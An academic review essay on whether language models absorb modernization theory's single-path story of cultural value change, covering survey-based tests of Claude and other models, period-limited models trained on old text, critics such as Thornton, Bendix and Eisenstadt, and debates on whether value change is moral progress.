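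Pourdavood argues that a principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" has no natural stopping point. A model that applies it when asked which groups it would not want as neighbours will accept every group. Answers about tolerance should then be extreme, while answers about God or national pride, which the principles don't push in one direction, should be more moderate. Claude's two scores fit this prediction.

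Pourdavood also concludes that Claude is more extreme than any human population, because its answers to 31 of 47 questions fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. This comparison exaggerates how unusual Claude is, because one person can be more extreme than a national average. Claude answered as one person might, giving the same answer in all five runs on 40 of the 47 questions. For example, it gave homosexuality a 10, while the highest country average was 9.02. Many people in the most tolerant countries also choose 10, but a country could average 10 only if every respondent did. Comparing Claude with individual respondents would show how unusual its combination of answers is.

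Pourdavood tested only finished models, so the constitution's own effect remains unclear. Pretraining and human feedback may also have contributed, as Pourdavood acknowledges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet (correlation 0.956). Anthropic trained both, so they may share much of their pretraining text as well as their principles, and either could explain the similarity. A better test would give copies of one pretrained model different constitutions and compare the results.

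Pourdavood added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" to the requests, naming one of 12 countries. For the 11 countries with survey data, this changed the position implied by Claude's advice in only 25 percent of cases, and 60 percent of those changes were towards the country's surveyed values. These results don't show whether Claude can describe Egyptian opinion, since the user asked what to do, not what Egyptians think.

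### The language of the question

Changing the language of a prompt is another way to look for the corpus's influence. A model asked a question in Hindi should draw more on what it learned from Hindi text. If that text were the main influence, answers from different companies' models should shift in roughly the same direction when the language changes.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice that three models gave on personal dilemmas across ten countries and seven languages. Switching to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but did not change GPT-5.4's. The companies' pretraining corpora may differ enough to explain this disagreement, but differences in post-training are at least as plausible an explanation.

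Overall, the models' advice was more individualist than the survey answers, with the largest gap in Nigeria. For Japan, however, the advice was too collectivist, and the study suggests that the models relied on traditional stereotypes of the country. Outdated descriptions of Japan in the corpus could explain this, whereas raters who rewarded individualism everywhere would have pushed the advice in the opposite direction.

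Answers to political questions give clearer evidence that pretraining text shapes what models say. Why Evolution Is True quotes The Economist's account of work by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put politically charged questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media were, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. Waight and colleagues conclude that state control of the media influences models through their training data. Each model's answers in every language came from the same course of training, so a company's general policy can't easily explain the differences between languages. But support for a government is not part of either value axis.

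None of these studies compared the same model before and after post-training, which would be the most direct way to measure what post-training adds. The Schwartz study described earlier did compare a model before and after instruction tuning, and found that the tuning changed how the model represented values, but it did not use either of the map's axes. Anthropic also treats the influence of behavioural training on Claude's values as an open question for researchers to test.

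### Models trained only on old text

A period-limited model learns only from text written before a chosen date. If the date is early enough, that text can't include the WVS or the postwar literature on economic development. It may still include stories of progress, since Victorian writers often ranked societies from savage to civilized. The cutoff therefore removes the modern version of the story but not necessarily the idea of a single path.

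Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931. In answers to survey questions from The Economist, talkie rated God as extremely important and described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Its answers also showed stronger support for law and order than those of any of the frontier models. National pride and the importance of God are two of the five questions on the traditional versus secular-rational axis.

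These answers are the best evidence so far that the corpus affects a model's position on the map. They don't isolate its effect, because talkie also differs from the frontier models in size and post-training. But the post-training is unlikely to have made talkie so traditional, because it relied on feedback from a modern AI system, which would probably make the answers more modern.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) explains how later influences can enter a period-limited model. Scanned books carry library stamps, web addresses and notes by modern editors. Talkie could name the American president of 1936, so some later text had evidently got into its corpus. Ordinary post-training also introduces modern influences, because human annotators and modern AI systems write the example answers in today's language and from today's point of view.

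Luo and colleagues tried to solve both problems with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913, and they removed as much later material as they could find. For post-training, they used example answers whose words all came from either a source passage written before 1913 or a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that contained other words.

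The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Period-limited models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff dates, while the probabilities from the modern model Llama-3.1-8B varied little with the date of the event. These tests check whether a model has kept to its period, but they don't measure its values. The post-training method could still be useful in research on values, because it trains a model to answer questions without introducing many modern opinions.

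Old text in other languages is harder to date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a Chinese model on nothing written after 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, but this method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. The final corpus of 12,262 books is much cleaner, but Liu still found post-1840 material in it, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

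Liu also trained a series of smaller models that differed only in their training text. For each model, Liu measured how hard accounts of events after 1840 were to predict, relative to accounts of events up to 1820, after adjusting for how hard the same passages were for a modern model to predict. A ratio of 1 would mean that accounts of the later events were no harder to predict. The ratio was 1.33 for the model whose corpus stopped at 1840, and 1.16 for the model whose corpus also included later court records. The two models' results began to differ for events in the 1820s, the decade when the added records begin.

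Since nothing else had changed, Liu could attribute the difference to the added text. No one has used such a series to measure positions on the two value axes, but researchers could do so by replacing the accounts of court events with questions about religion, authority and tolerance.

A suitable pair of English models already exists. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested talkie alongside a model of the same size and family trained on web text. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on texts published between 1831 and 1930. On fill-in-the-blank questions, talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the web model. The benchmark measures knowledge, reasoning and style, so it doesn't show where either model would fall on the values map. Asking both models the map's ten questions would be a relatively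 easy first test of the corpus's influence.

### Modern models imitating the past

Training a new model is expensive, so researchers have tried to make modern models answer as if they belonged to an earlier period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) first asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 came far closer to the style of the period.

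Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of texts, worked better. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini produced text that the dating program could hardly distinguish from real period text. People could still tell the difference. In a separate test, experts saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a real period source. They picked correctly 56 percent of the time, chose a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's answer 30 percent of the time, and chose an answer from one of the two ordinary models the rest of the time. A modern model that writes in a historical style may therefore keep some modern assumptions, which makes it a poor substitute for a period-limited model in an experiment on what causes the pattern.

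Newer models are much better at imitating historical style. In the Chronologic tests, the dating program placed GPT-6 Astra's answers an average of four years from the intended date. But the best score for writing passages that fit a particular time and author was 71.7, while real passages from the period average 90. Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate whatever separates the past from current norms. For example, characters in nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women can be excessively pious.

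The one-path assumption would predict this exaggerated piety, which makes the past seem more traditional than it was. In the survey tests, by contrast, models usually understated how much opinion had changed between two dates. These results could both occur if a model has learned that the past was generally more religious but has learned few details about particular decades. It would then apply the general pattern to a story set in the 1850s, but give figures close to its estimates for the present when asked for survey percentages from 1999. No one has tested this explanation directly.

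Fine-tuning can also show which associations a model picks up from each decade's books. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and fine-tuned three models separately on each decade's novels. They asked each version to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" and counted who appeared in the answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3 70B as percentages of 50 completions.

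| Answer | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive is a woman | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Woman's relationship with her fiancé is same-sex | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Mathematician is Black | 28 | 26 | 28 | 22 | 28 | 14 | 6 |
| Defacing of a monument involves Islam | 22 | 34 | 18 | 36 | 26 | 38 | 48 |

Later novels made the model more likely to describe women as chief executives and to mention same-sex relationships. They also made it less likely to describe mathematicians as Black and more likely to associate Islam with vandalism. The corpus covers seven decades and contains some trends towards tolerance and some away from it, so its text did not simply become more tolerant with each decade.

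The numbers are small, since each completion accounts for two percentage points. Female chief executives, for example, increased from four completions to eleven. The novels are also bestsellers in English, mostly by white authors from Christian backgrounds. Madhusudan and colleagues found similar patterns in all three models, which supports their conclusion that the books caused the differences. But they measured associations between groups and roles, not positions on the map. A novel can associate Muslims with vandalism without showing whether its readers trust strangers or believe in God.

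### An experiment that could isolate the cause

A convincing experiment would start by training several models of the same size and design on equal amounts of text. One would train on an ordinary modern corpus, a second on that corpus without writing about modernization and development, and a third on that corpus without published survey results and news reports about them. Researchers would replace the removed text with other text from the same years and languages, so that the corpora matched in size, recency and share of English. Training each model several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

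Researchers would measure every model before and after the same post-training. A model with only pretraining may not follow instructions, so they would need to compare the probabilities it gives to different endings of a sentence. For example, they could compare the probabilities of "acceptable" and "wrong" after "In 1999, most people in Zimbabwe thought that divorce was". They would use the same measure after post-training so that the two results are comparable.

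The most informative countries would again be those whose surveyed values stayed the same or reversed direction. The table shows invented results for these countries. Each number is the average distance that a model wrongly moves them towards the secular and self-expressive corner.

| Corpus | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modern text | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Without writing about development | 0.04 | 0.11 |

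In this example, removing the writing about development reduces the error by 0.08 before post-training but by only 0.04 afterwards. Post-training adds 0.03 to the first model's error and 0.07 to the second's, so it restores much of the error that the filtering removed. A researcher who tested only the finished models would measure half of the text's effect and might conclude that the text mattered little. Researchers could repeat post-training with different raters or written principles to find out which part of it was responsible.

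Period-limited models need a separate comparison, because a model whose training text stops at 1930 can't be expected to describe Zimbabwe in 1999. Researchers could ask both versions of talkie about dates that both corpora cover, such as Italy in 1880 and 1920. No surveys from those years can show which model is right. But if only the web version described a steady move away from religion, later writing would be the likely source. If both did, the idea would have to come from something the older and newer texts share.

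Liu's small models took about four hours each to train on a single high-end chip, but models that small may learn too little about Zimbabwe to represent its history at all. Researchers can train matched models with 13 billion parameters, as Talkie shows, but at a much higher cost.

Filtering is also difficult because facts about a country often appear alongside stories of its development. An article on South Korea's industrialization may report church attendance in one sentence and describe the country as catching up with the West in the next. Removing the whole article would also remove facts about South Korea, and the model might make larger errors simply because it lacked those facts. Researchers could help control for this by training another model with an equal number of articles about the same countries removed, choosing articles that contain no story of progress.

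The pattern might remain after all this filtering, because a model could also infer it from the differences between rich and poor countries. Researchers could not filter out those differences without removing much of the information a model needs to describe the countries accurately.

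## What the critics of modernization theory object to

Long before language models existed, people inferred change over time from differences between rich and poor countries. Arland Thornton calls this "reading history sideways" and argues that it gave Europeans a false history of their own families. This is one of five main objections to modernization theory. Most of the critics were responding to the classical theory, so some of their arguments don't apply to Inglehart and Welzel's revised version. But a language model could have learned either version from its training text, so those arguments may still apply to the model.

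### Reading history sideways

From the eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, many scholars assumed that all societies pass through the same stages at different speeds. If that were true, a society at an early stage could stand in for the past of a society at a later one, and scholars could write Europe's history by comparing living peoples. According to *Reading History Sideways Overview*, a summary of Thornton's argument, the anthropologist Edward Tylor thought few would dispute this ranking, from lowest to highest: Australian (meaning Aboriginal), Tahitian, Aztec, Chinese, Italian, with the English ultimately at the top. Scholars also used such rankings to predict the future of Asia and Africa.

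*Reading History Sideways* (Thornton, 2005) describes how scholars inferred the history of the family from differences between societies. They noticed that people in northwest Europe lived in small households, married late or not at all, and chose their own partners. In many other parts of the world, households were large, nearly everyone married young, and parents arranged the marriages. The scholars concluded that northwest Europe had once been like the rest of the world and had then gone through a great family transition. Research from the 1960s onward showed that the supposedly recent pattern probably went back at least to the 1300s, before which there is very little evidence. Many historians now regard the great transition as a myth.

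The method can't show when a change happened either. In *A Response to 2005 Social Science History Association Meetings Session* (2006), Thornton explains that the scholars compared peoples rather than periods, so their comparisons had no dates. They broadly agreed on how family life had changed but disagreed widely about when.

Thornton was replying to Steven Ruggles, who thought the book misjudged the older scholars. Ruggles argued that family life did change after 1850, and that writers who discussed the change were usually describing what they had seen. Thornton agrees that families changed greatly after 1800. But by 1803, Malthus, Adam Smith and others had already reported parts of an earlier transition, and Malthus could not have observed trends since ancient times himself. The dispute is about how many scholars read history sideways, and Ruggles's argument is not evidence that the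 method works.

An invented example shows how the error arises. Suppose a country's self-expression score is a fixed contribution from its heritage plus 0.1 units for every $10,000 of income per person. Country A has an income of $50,000 and a heritage contribution of 0.5, so it scores 1.0. Country B has an income of $10,000 and a heritage contribution of 0, so it scores 0.1. When A's income was $10,000, it scored 0.6. Someone who saw only the two countries' current incomes and scores would conclude that A had scored 0.1 then, and that each $10,000 adds 0.225 units, more than twice the true effect. This estimate of A's past score is 0.5 too low because it leaves out A's heritage, which A had all along, just as northwest Europe had long had small households.

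This objection applies fully to classical theorists who treated poor countries as earlier versions of rich ones, but only partly to Inglehart and Welzel, who have surveyed the same countries repeatedly and try to separate the effect of heritage from that of income. Their theory has also had some success, since nearly all of the 40 countries in Daryani and colleagues' study drifted towards the secular and self-expression poles. People in richer countries do tend to hold those values, and such differences between countries are a good source of hypotheses about change, but not a record of it.

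People make Thornton's error with the values map when they treat the positions of countries at one date as successive stages of development. For example, far fewer Australians than Pakistanis now want children to learn obedience. Support for obedience has fallen in Australia and grown in Pakistan, but a reader who had only the latest figures might infer that it falls as countries develop and so was once higher in both.

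A benchmark that scores only present positions can lead to the same mistake. A model could score well with only the latest figures, while inferring Pakistan's past from its lower income. Anyone who took the high score as evidence that the model has learned how cultures change would be reading history sideways. The benchmark would need to include earlier dates, because adding more countries wouldn't fix the problem.

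Researchers could also test directly whether a model reads history sideways. They could ask it about South Korea in the early 1980s, then compare its answers with South Korean surveys from that time and with recent surveys of countries that are now about as poor as South Korea was then. If its errors consistently leaned towards the recent surveys, the model would be using today's poor countries as a substitute for South Korea's past.

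Existing results suggest that models don't consistently read sideways. In the invented example, doing so exaggerated how much country A had changed, but the models in the survey tests usually understated change. Models may still read sideways when describing periods before surveys began.

### Tradition and modernity as opposites

In *Modernization and Inequality* (1965), the sociologist Reinhard Bendix traced modernization theory to ideas Europeans formed in response to the industrial and French revolutions. He identified three assumptions in the theory: that traditional and modern societies are mutually exclusive types, that societies change mainly from within, and that industrialization eventually has the same effects everywhere.

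The first assumption rests on lists that contrast traditional attributes with modern ones. Max Weber called such lists ideal types, meaning simplified models that exaggerate a contrast to make it clear. *Towards a Definition of Modernization* (Bendix, 1966) repeats his warning that anyone who arranges ideal types in a sequence will be tempted to mistake the sequence for history. Bendix thought it useless to give "tradition" one meaning that covered a European church that claimed to be for everyone, Chinese Confucianism and state examinations, and an Indian caste system that divided people by birth. The modern also did not simply replace the traditional in Europe, for aristocrats went on governing long after the economic basis of their status had weakened.

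Tipps (1973), in *Modernization Theory and the Comparative Study of Societies*, adds that theorists described modern society first and then labelled everything else traditional, rather than deriving their idea of tradition from observation. Drawing on Joseph Gusfield and other critics, Tipps argues that old institutions survive in industrial societies and often help them develop. Countries can also adopt modern things one at a time. People can use transistor radios to reinforce traditional values, and a reactionary regime can have a technologically advanced army.

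The revised theory avoids the crudest form of this mistake. It has two axes instead of the classical theory's one, and it predicts that heritage will persist, so a country can be secular and survival-minded, or rich and religious. But each axis runs between two opposites and combines several attitudes that need not go together. A patriotic atheist and an unpatriotic believer could both end up near the middle of the traditional versus secular-rational axis, for opposite reasons. Bendix advised treating such clusters of attributes as hypotheses, and there is good reason to do so, since Korotayev and colleagues found that values correlate differently in Europe than in Asia and Africa.

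Tipps also thought that the theory's defenders, in revising it, had replaced definite but doubtful claims with vaguer ones, which made it harder to refute. Inglehart and Welzel's version is open to this criticism, because they can attribute an unexpected path to heritage, leaders or national events afterwards. But it still makes some predictions that could prove false. It implies that a long period of growing prosperity should not usually weaken emancipative values, so the declines in these values in Russia and Turkey count against it, or at least show that other influences can outweigh security.

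A model that has learned tradition and modernity as opposites should make mistakes about people who combine them. For example, if a prompt describes a woman in Lagos as a software engineer, the model might predict that she rarely goes to church. Researchers could ask a model to estimate the religious views of Nigerian university graduates and compare its estimates with graduates' answers in the survey. The entangled steering vectors suggest that models may link such traits too closely, but they don't show how models describe actual groups of people.

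Tipps also discusses the theory's origins at length. American social scientists developed it after the Second World War, when the United States was prosperous, confident and competing with the Soviet Union for influence over newly independent countries. He argues that they judged other societies against an idealized America. He also writes that this history can explain the theory's errors, but that proving it has any takes evidence about the societies themselves. Similarly, much of a language model's training text is in English, which is a reason to check its account of Pakistan but doesn't prove the account wrong.

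### Many ways of being modern

The sociologist S. N. Eisenstadt opened *Multiple Modernities*, a 2000 special issue of the journal *Dædalus*, by arguing against Bendix's third assumption. In his view, the modernization theories of the 1950s and the classical sociology of Marx, Durkheim and, on one reading, Weber all rested on the assumption that the culture and institutions of modern Europe would eventually prevail in every modernizing society.

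Eisenstadt accepts that in most modernizing societies, cities grew, modern education and mass communication spread, and people became more individualistic. But he argues that these societies organized the changes in very different ways, and that the differences were not leftovers from the past. He regards Soviet communism, fascism and religious fundamentalism as modern, even when they oppose the West or modernity itself. They share a belief that the social order is not simply given, so people can argue about it and remake it. The West modernized first and remains a reference point, but its version of modernity is one of several.

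Inglehart and Welzel agree that modernization is not Westernization, so Eisenstadt's main thesis does not refute their theory. The general trend he describes even includes the growth of individualism that they predict. But their values map compares societies by how far they have moved along two shared axes, while Eisenstadt holds that societies can also differ in what they are trying to become.

The revival of Islam in Turkey, which the sociologist Nilüfer Göle discusses in the same issue, shows why this matters. If a student from a secular family became devout, joined an Islamic movement and started signing petitions, her answers would move towards the traditional pole on one axis and towards self-expression on the other. The map can show this combination, but the first change counts as a move towards tradition. Göle asks whether the movement is really a critical re-evaluation of modernity,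 and more surveys with the same ten questions would not settle that.

The idea of multiple modernities has the opposite weakness, because if liberal democracy, communism, fascism and fundamentalism are all modern, it's hard to say which recent movement would not be. Eisenstadt acknowledges that it is hard to define what they have in common. His account is also little help in predicting how a country's survey answers will change over the next ten years, whereas the revised theory makes predictions that survey results can contradict.

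Governments have since adopted programmes that resemble what Eisenstadt described. In *Non-Western Modernization*, Yan, Zhang and Nordmann (2026) summarize a workshop on states such as China, Russia and India that promote technological development while rejecting or neglecting liberal political values. Russia, for example, launched a programme of "conservative modernization" in 2009. But Yan and colleagues found it hard to abandon a general definition of modernization, because all these programmes seem to promise some change from traditional ways of living and thinking. The programmes reflect what governments want, which may differ from what citizens believe.

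A model that assumes only one kind of modernity might describe a richer, better-educated Iran as more Western, or treat every religious revival as a temporary delay. Tests based on the values map would detect some of these errors, such as a predicted fall in religious belief that did not happen. But they could not show whether a model can identify a new form of modern life, because they score every society on the same two axes.

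### Living societies as someone else's past

In *Time and the Other* (1983), the anthropologist Johannes Fabian pointed out a contradiction in his own field. During fieldwork, anthropologists talk with the people they study and live through the same events, but they often wrote about those people as if they belonged to an earlier age. Fabian called this the denial of coevalness, meaning a refusal to treat the people described as contemporaries. Social evolutionists had been more open about it. In *Dilemmas of development discourse* (1991), Nederveen Pieterse recounts that they saw peoples at supposedly earlier stages as "contemporary ancestors".

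The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty makes a related argument in *Provincializing Europe* (2000). He criticizes what he calls historicism, a way of thinking in which modernity, capitalism and civilization appear "first in Europe and then elsewhere", in the words of a summary on the history website Not Even Past. This way of thinking allowed defenders of empire to tell Indians and Africans that they were not yet ready to govern themselves and would have to wait.

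Thornton objects to bad evidence, while Fabian and Chakrabarty object to where a stage theory places people. Even if a forecast that Ghana will become more secular proved right, describing Ghanaians today as living in Europe's past would be misleading. They have mobile phones and relatives in London, and their religious movements are often recent. But insisting that everyone lives in one shared modern time can also mislead, by hiding how people understand their own history.

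The classical theory is clearly open to this objection, but the revised theory need not be. It explains the values of people in poor countries by the insecurity they experience now, so it doesn't have to treat them as survivors from an earlier age. Inglehart and Welzel also don't claim that every low-income society is moving towards Sweden's corner of the map. The language that goes with the map is harder to defend. When the World Values Survey describes movement towards that corner as humanity's moral progress, it invites readers to see everyone elsewhere as behind, whether or not the values in that corner are better.

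The problem could be partly literal in a language model, whose picture of a poor country may be out of date if much of the text about that country is old or written by foreigners. The models that Daryani and colleagues tested seemed to lag by several years on average, although the measure was weak. Comparing the lag for rich and poor countries, after allowing for how often each was surveyed, would show whether models place poor countries further back in their own past.

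Researchers could also ask models to describe churchgoing in Ghana and in the American state of Georgia, then count phrases such as "still", "not yet" and "even today". Both places are religious. If these phrases appeared much more often for Ghana, the model would be describing churchgoing as current in Georgia and as a leftover from the past in Ghana, even if it got every percentage right.

### Societies that shape one another

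Critics also object to Bendix's second assumption, that societies change mainly from within. Tipps argues that a theory that leaves out war, conquest, colonial rule and trade cannot explain the countries that emerged from European empires. Dependency theorists, many of them Latin American, treat these relationships as central. *Modernization Theory, Underdevelopment and Multiple Modernities*, a chapter of *Connected Sociologies*, reviews their arguments.

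Theotonio Dos Santos defined dependence as a situation in which the growth of one economy shapes another that is subject to it. According to Alejandro Portes and others, rich countries industrialized quickly because poorer ones supplied them with raw materials and an economic surplus. On this view, poverty was not the condition every country started from. Samir Amin, for instance, argued that parts of Africa were virtually outside the world market until colonial powers turned them into economies that the market dominated.

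If this is right, reading history sideways fails for another reason. Eighteenth-century England did not develop in a world that richer industrial countries already controlled, so a poor country today can't be a copy of what England once was.

Dependency theory had problems too. Sanjaya Lall objected that no clear line separates dependent economies from others, and that being less developed is not the same as being dependent. According to the chapter, the theory also seemed to leave no important role for local conditions and histories. Defenders of modernization theory can also point to South Korea and Taiwan, former Japanese colonies that became rich by exporting to wealthy countries. Dependency theory is mainly about economies, so it explains little about what people in a dependent country will come to believe.

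Bendix offers a more moderate version. He argues that the industrial revolution in England and the political revolution in France made every other country a follower. Followers can borrow the latest technology and ideas without repeating the steps that led to them, and their governments usually play a larger part in modernization. Events can therefore happen in a different order. Western European countries extended the vote gradually and reached universal suffrage only around the time of the First World War or later, while countries that became independent after 1945 often introduced it at or near the beginning. Educated people in follower societies also tend to divide over whether to imitate the leading countries or defend local traditions.

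The revised theory makes some room for outside influences. For example, it treats decades of communist rule, which the Soviet Union imposed in many countries, as a lasting effect on values. But its main explanations, such as income and the kind of work people do, are measures of one country at a time. Welzel, who helped to build the revised theory, goes further in later work with Akaliyski. They amend the theory by explaining the divide between the European Union and its eastern neighbours through how each country saw the West. This explanation is close to Bendix's division between imitators and defenders of tradition.

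The usual tests of language models also treat countries separately, because each prompt names one country and one year. A model that relied on a country's own level of development would miss changes that depend on its relations with other countries. Its errors should be largest where international alignments shifted, as in Turkey when its hopes of joining the European Union faded. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's errors for countries whose alignment changed with its errors for countries at similar incomes whose alignment did not.

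### When people act on the story

Ideas about development also pass from one society to another. Thornton's second thesis is that these ideas have changed how people live. His full definition of developmental idealism has four connected parts:

- A modern society, which is industrial, urban, educated and technologically advanced, is good and worth pursuing.
- A modern family is good too. It is small, its members are independent, women have high status, and couples marry later and choose each other.
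- Modern societies and modern families help to cause each other.
- People have a right to be free and equal, and their relationships should rest on consent.

Thornton argues that the spread of these beliefs helped lower birth rates, raise the age of marriage, increase divorce and give young people more independence. Many people resisted the beliefs or adapted them to local customs, and the result was often a mixture. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility*, a review of research, includes developmental idealism among the possible influences on falling birth rates. Its effect is hard to separate from those of income, schooling and contraception because they all often change together.

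If Thornton is right, modernization theory may be partly self-fulfilling. For example, a government that believes prosperous countries have small families might promote contraception and later marriage, and the birth rate might fall as the economy grows. Surveys and statistics would then show the link between development and family life that the theory predicts, but part of the link would exist because officials had believed in it. The prediction would still be correct, though it would be weaker evidence that development alone produces the change.

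A widely used language model could have a similar effect. A student might ask it whether arranged marriage will disappear in her country, a ministry how attitudes to large families will change, and a journalist which customs are out of date. If the answers consistently presented one direction as normal and inevitable, some people would adjust their expectations, and perhaps their plans. Some would also publish the answers, and developers might later train new models on them.

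Existing evidence covers only the first step. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* recorded mostly individualist advice, which shows that models can lean in one direction, but it did not test whether people followed the advice or whether their values changed. Schools, television and aid programmes have long spread developmental idealism, so a model might add little to what people already hear.

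The effect could also be the opposite. If people came to see chatbots as a foreign influence, the chatbots' advice could provoke the kind of rejection that Akaliyski and Welzel describe in Russia and Turkey.

To measure the immediate effect, researchers could randomly assign people in several countries to discuss the future of family life with one of two versions of a model. One version would present change as a single path to modernity, and the other would describe several possible paths, including reversals. Before the conversation and again some months later, participants would say what they expected to happen in their country and what they wanted for their own children. If the two groups came to differ in what they expected but not in what they wanted, the effect could still matter, because people who think a change is inevitable may stop opposing it.

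## Whether the direction of value change is moral progress

Whether a language model does harm by making a change in values seem inevitable depends on whether the change is bad. Some philosophers argue that the long shift towards tolerance and equality is moral progress. If they are right, a model that leans towards later values may also lean towards better ones.

### Trend, forecast and norm

Three claims about changing values are easy to confuse: that acceptance of divorce, for example, rose in most surveyed countries (a trend), that it will keep rising (a forecast), and that it should (a norm). The World Values Survey combined the trend with the norm when it described movement across its cultural map as a moral progression. Everyday words such as "progressive" and "backward" also combine the two, so a model can learn to do so from ordinary text.

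Suppose a country's average acceptance of divorce, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.3 to 0.4 in one decade and to 0.5 in the next. Extending the line gives 0.6 after another decade, but 1.1 after six, which is off the scale. A forecast therefore has to claim that the causes of the rise will continue and that nothing will outweigh them. In Russia and Turkey something did outweigh them, since emancipative values fell there while incomes grew.

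Even a well-founded forecast of how values will change would not show that the change is good. Demographers can predict that a population will age without thinking that ageing is good. Nor is a change more likely to happen because it is good. Ending slavery was right even in centuries when it looked unlikely. People also combine views about the current trend, its future and its merit in different ways. A religious conservative may agree that her country is becoming more secular, expect this to continue, and regret it.

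Concluding that the trend is moral progress requires a further premise that connects how values change with which values are right. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have made the most ambitious attempt to supply that premise.

### The argument from convergence

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that humanity has become more liberal because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless coercion and violence. He cites changes over several centuries as evidence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, and most have given up judicial torture. No country was democratic by modern standards in 1800, and about half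 are now.

Huemer thinks these changes are too orderly to be accidental. They concern many separate issues but fit one coherent outlook, they have continued in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain them. American racial attitudes, for example, changed within decades of the 1960s. Appealing to cultural change doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same way.

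Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers. In any society, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its moral errors, though rarely all of them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once a society has accepted the reformers' view, the next generation can notice further errors. Huemer compares this with science, where societies that once had very different creation stories now agree that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. On this account, if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to recognize the injustice eventually and end the practice, even though the injustice itself doesn't physically cause anything.

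Huemer also considers a rival explanation that closely resembles modernization theory. People might have an inherited tendency to hold illiberal values when they are poor and insecure, and liberal ones when they are safe and prosperous. He rejects this because he sees no reason why natural selection would have favoured such a tendency, and he points out that the aristocrats of the past were rich, secure and illiberal.

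Both reasons can be challenged. In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals. For example, rich people save more than poor people, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. So a duke surrounded by poverty and war is a poor guide to what happens when a whole population becomes secure. Hanson concludes that the data fit the usual social-science account, in which growing wealth changes values in predictable ways, much better than the idea that people are slowly discovering moral truth.

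### Inclusiveness and security

The other reason fails if a tendency to respond to danger would have been useful to our ancestors. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell argue for a tendency of this kind in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. In their account, evolution gave people a capacity for both inclusion and exclusion rather than a fixed tribal morality, and conditions determine which one develops. Suspicion of outsiders protects the group when they bring violence or disease, but when they don't, people can safely extend moral concern to strangers, and even to some animals.

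Buchanan and Powell regard growing inclusiveness as real moral progress, but they write that the trajectory "is not inevitable or perhaps even probable". According to *Naturalizing Moral Regression*, a chapter of their book, exclusive moralities can return if enough people believe that outsiders endanger them, even if that belief is false.

Like Inglehart and Welzel's account, theirs makes security the main condition for change, but it covers less of the values map. Inclusiveness overlaps with tolerance, which is part of the survival versus self-expression axis. Inclusiveness has no obvious connection with whether God is important in someone's life, so their account gives no reason to regard movement towards the secular-rational pole as progress.

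### Convergence without moral truth

Antirealists, who deny that moral truths exist apart from human attitudes, reply to Huemer that the changes he lists were not independent of one another. Campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped, and the women's movement and the civil rights movement both appealed to rights. Countries also negotiated with, copied and pressured each other. Most governments agreed on the content of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations rather than discovering it separately. The Second World War had shown them what could happen when such rights were ignored.

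Societies that industrialized also came to face similar problems, which often have similar solutions. Reasoning can contribute to value change without discovering any independent truth, because people dislike being inconsistent. Someone who thinks taxpayers deserve a vote and learns that women pay taxes has to find a relevant difference or change her mind.

The timing of abolition supports this answer. People had long argued against slavery, but abolitionist campaigns succeeded when wage labour offered a workable alternative. Huemer can reply that economic change removed an obstacle to seeing the moral truth, or to acting on it. But then economic change explains the timing of abolition, and it is unclear what the moral truth adds.

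*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concludes that agreement can arise for reasons unrelated to truth, so a realist needs separate evidence that people converged for the right reasons. But someone can reject realism and still believe in moral progress. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* defends a moderate version of the idea that morality develops in a direction, explains that development by cultural evolution, and argues that realism can't account for it.

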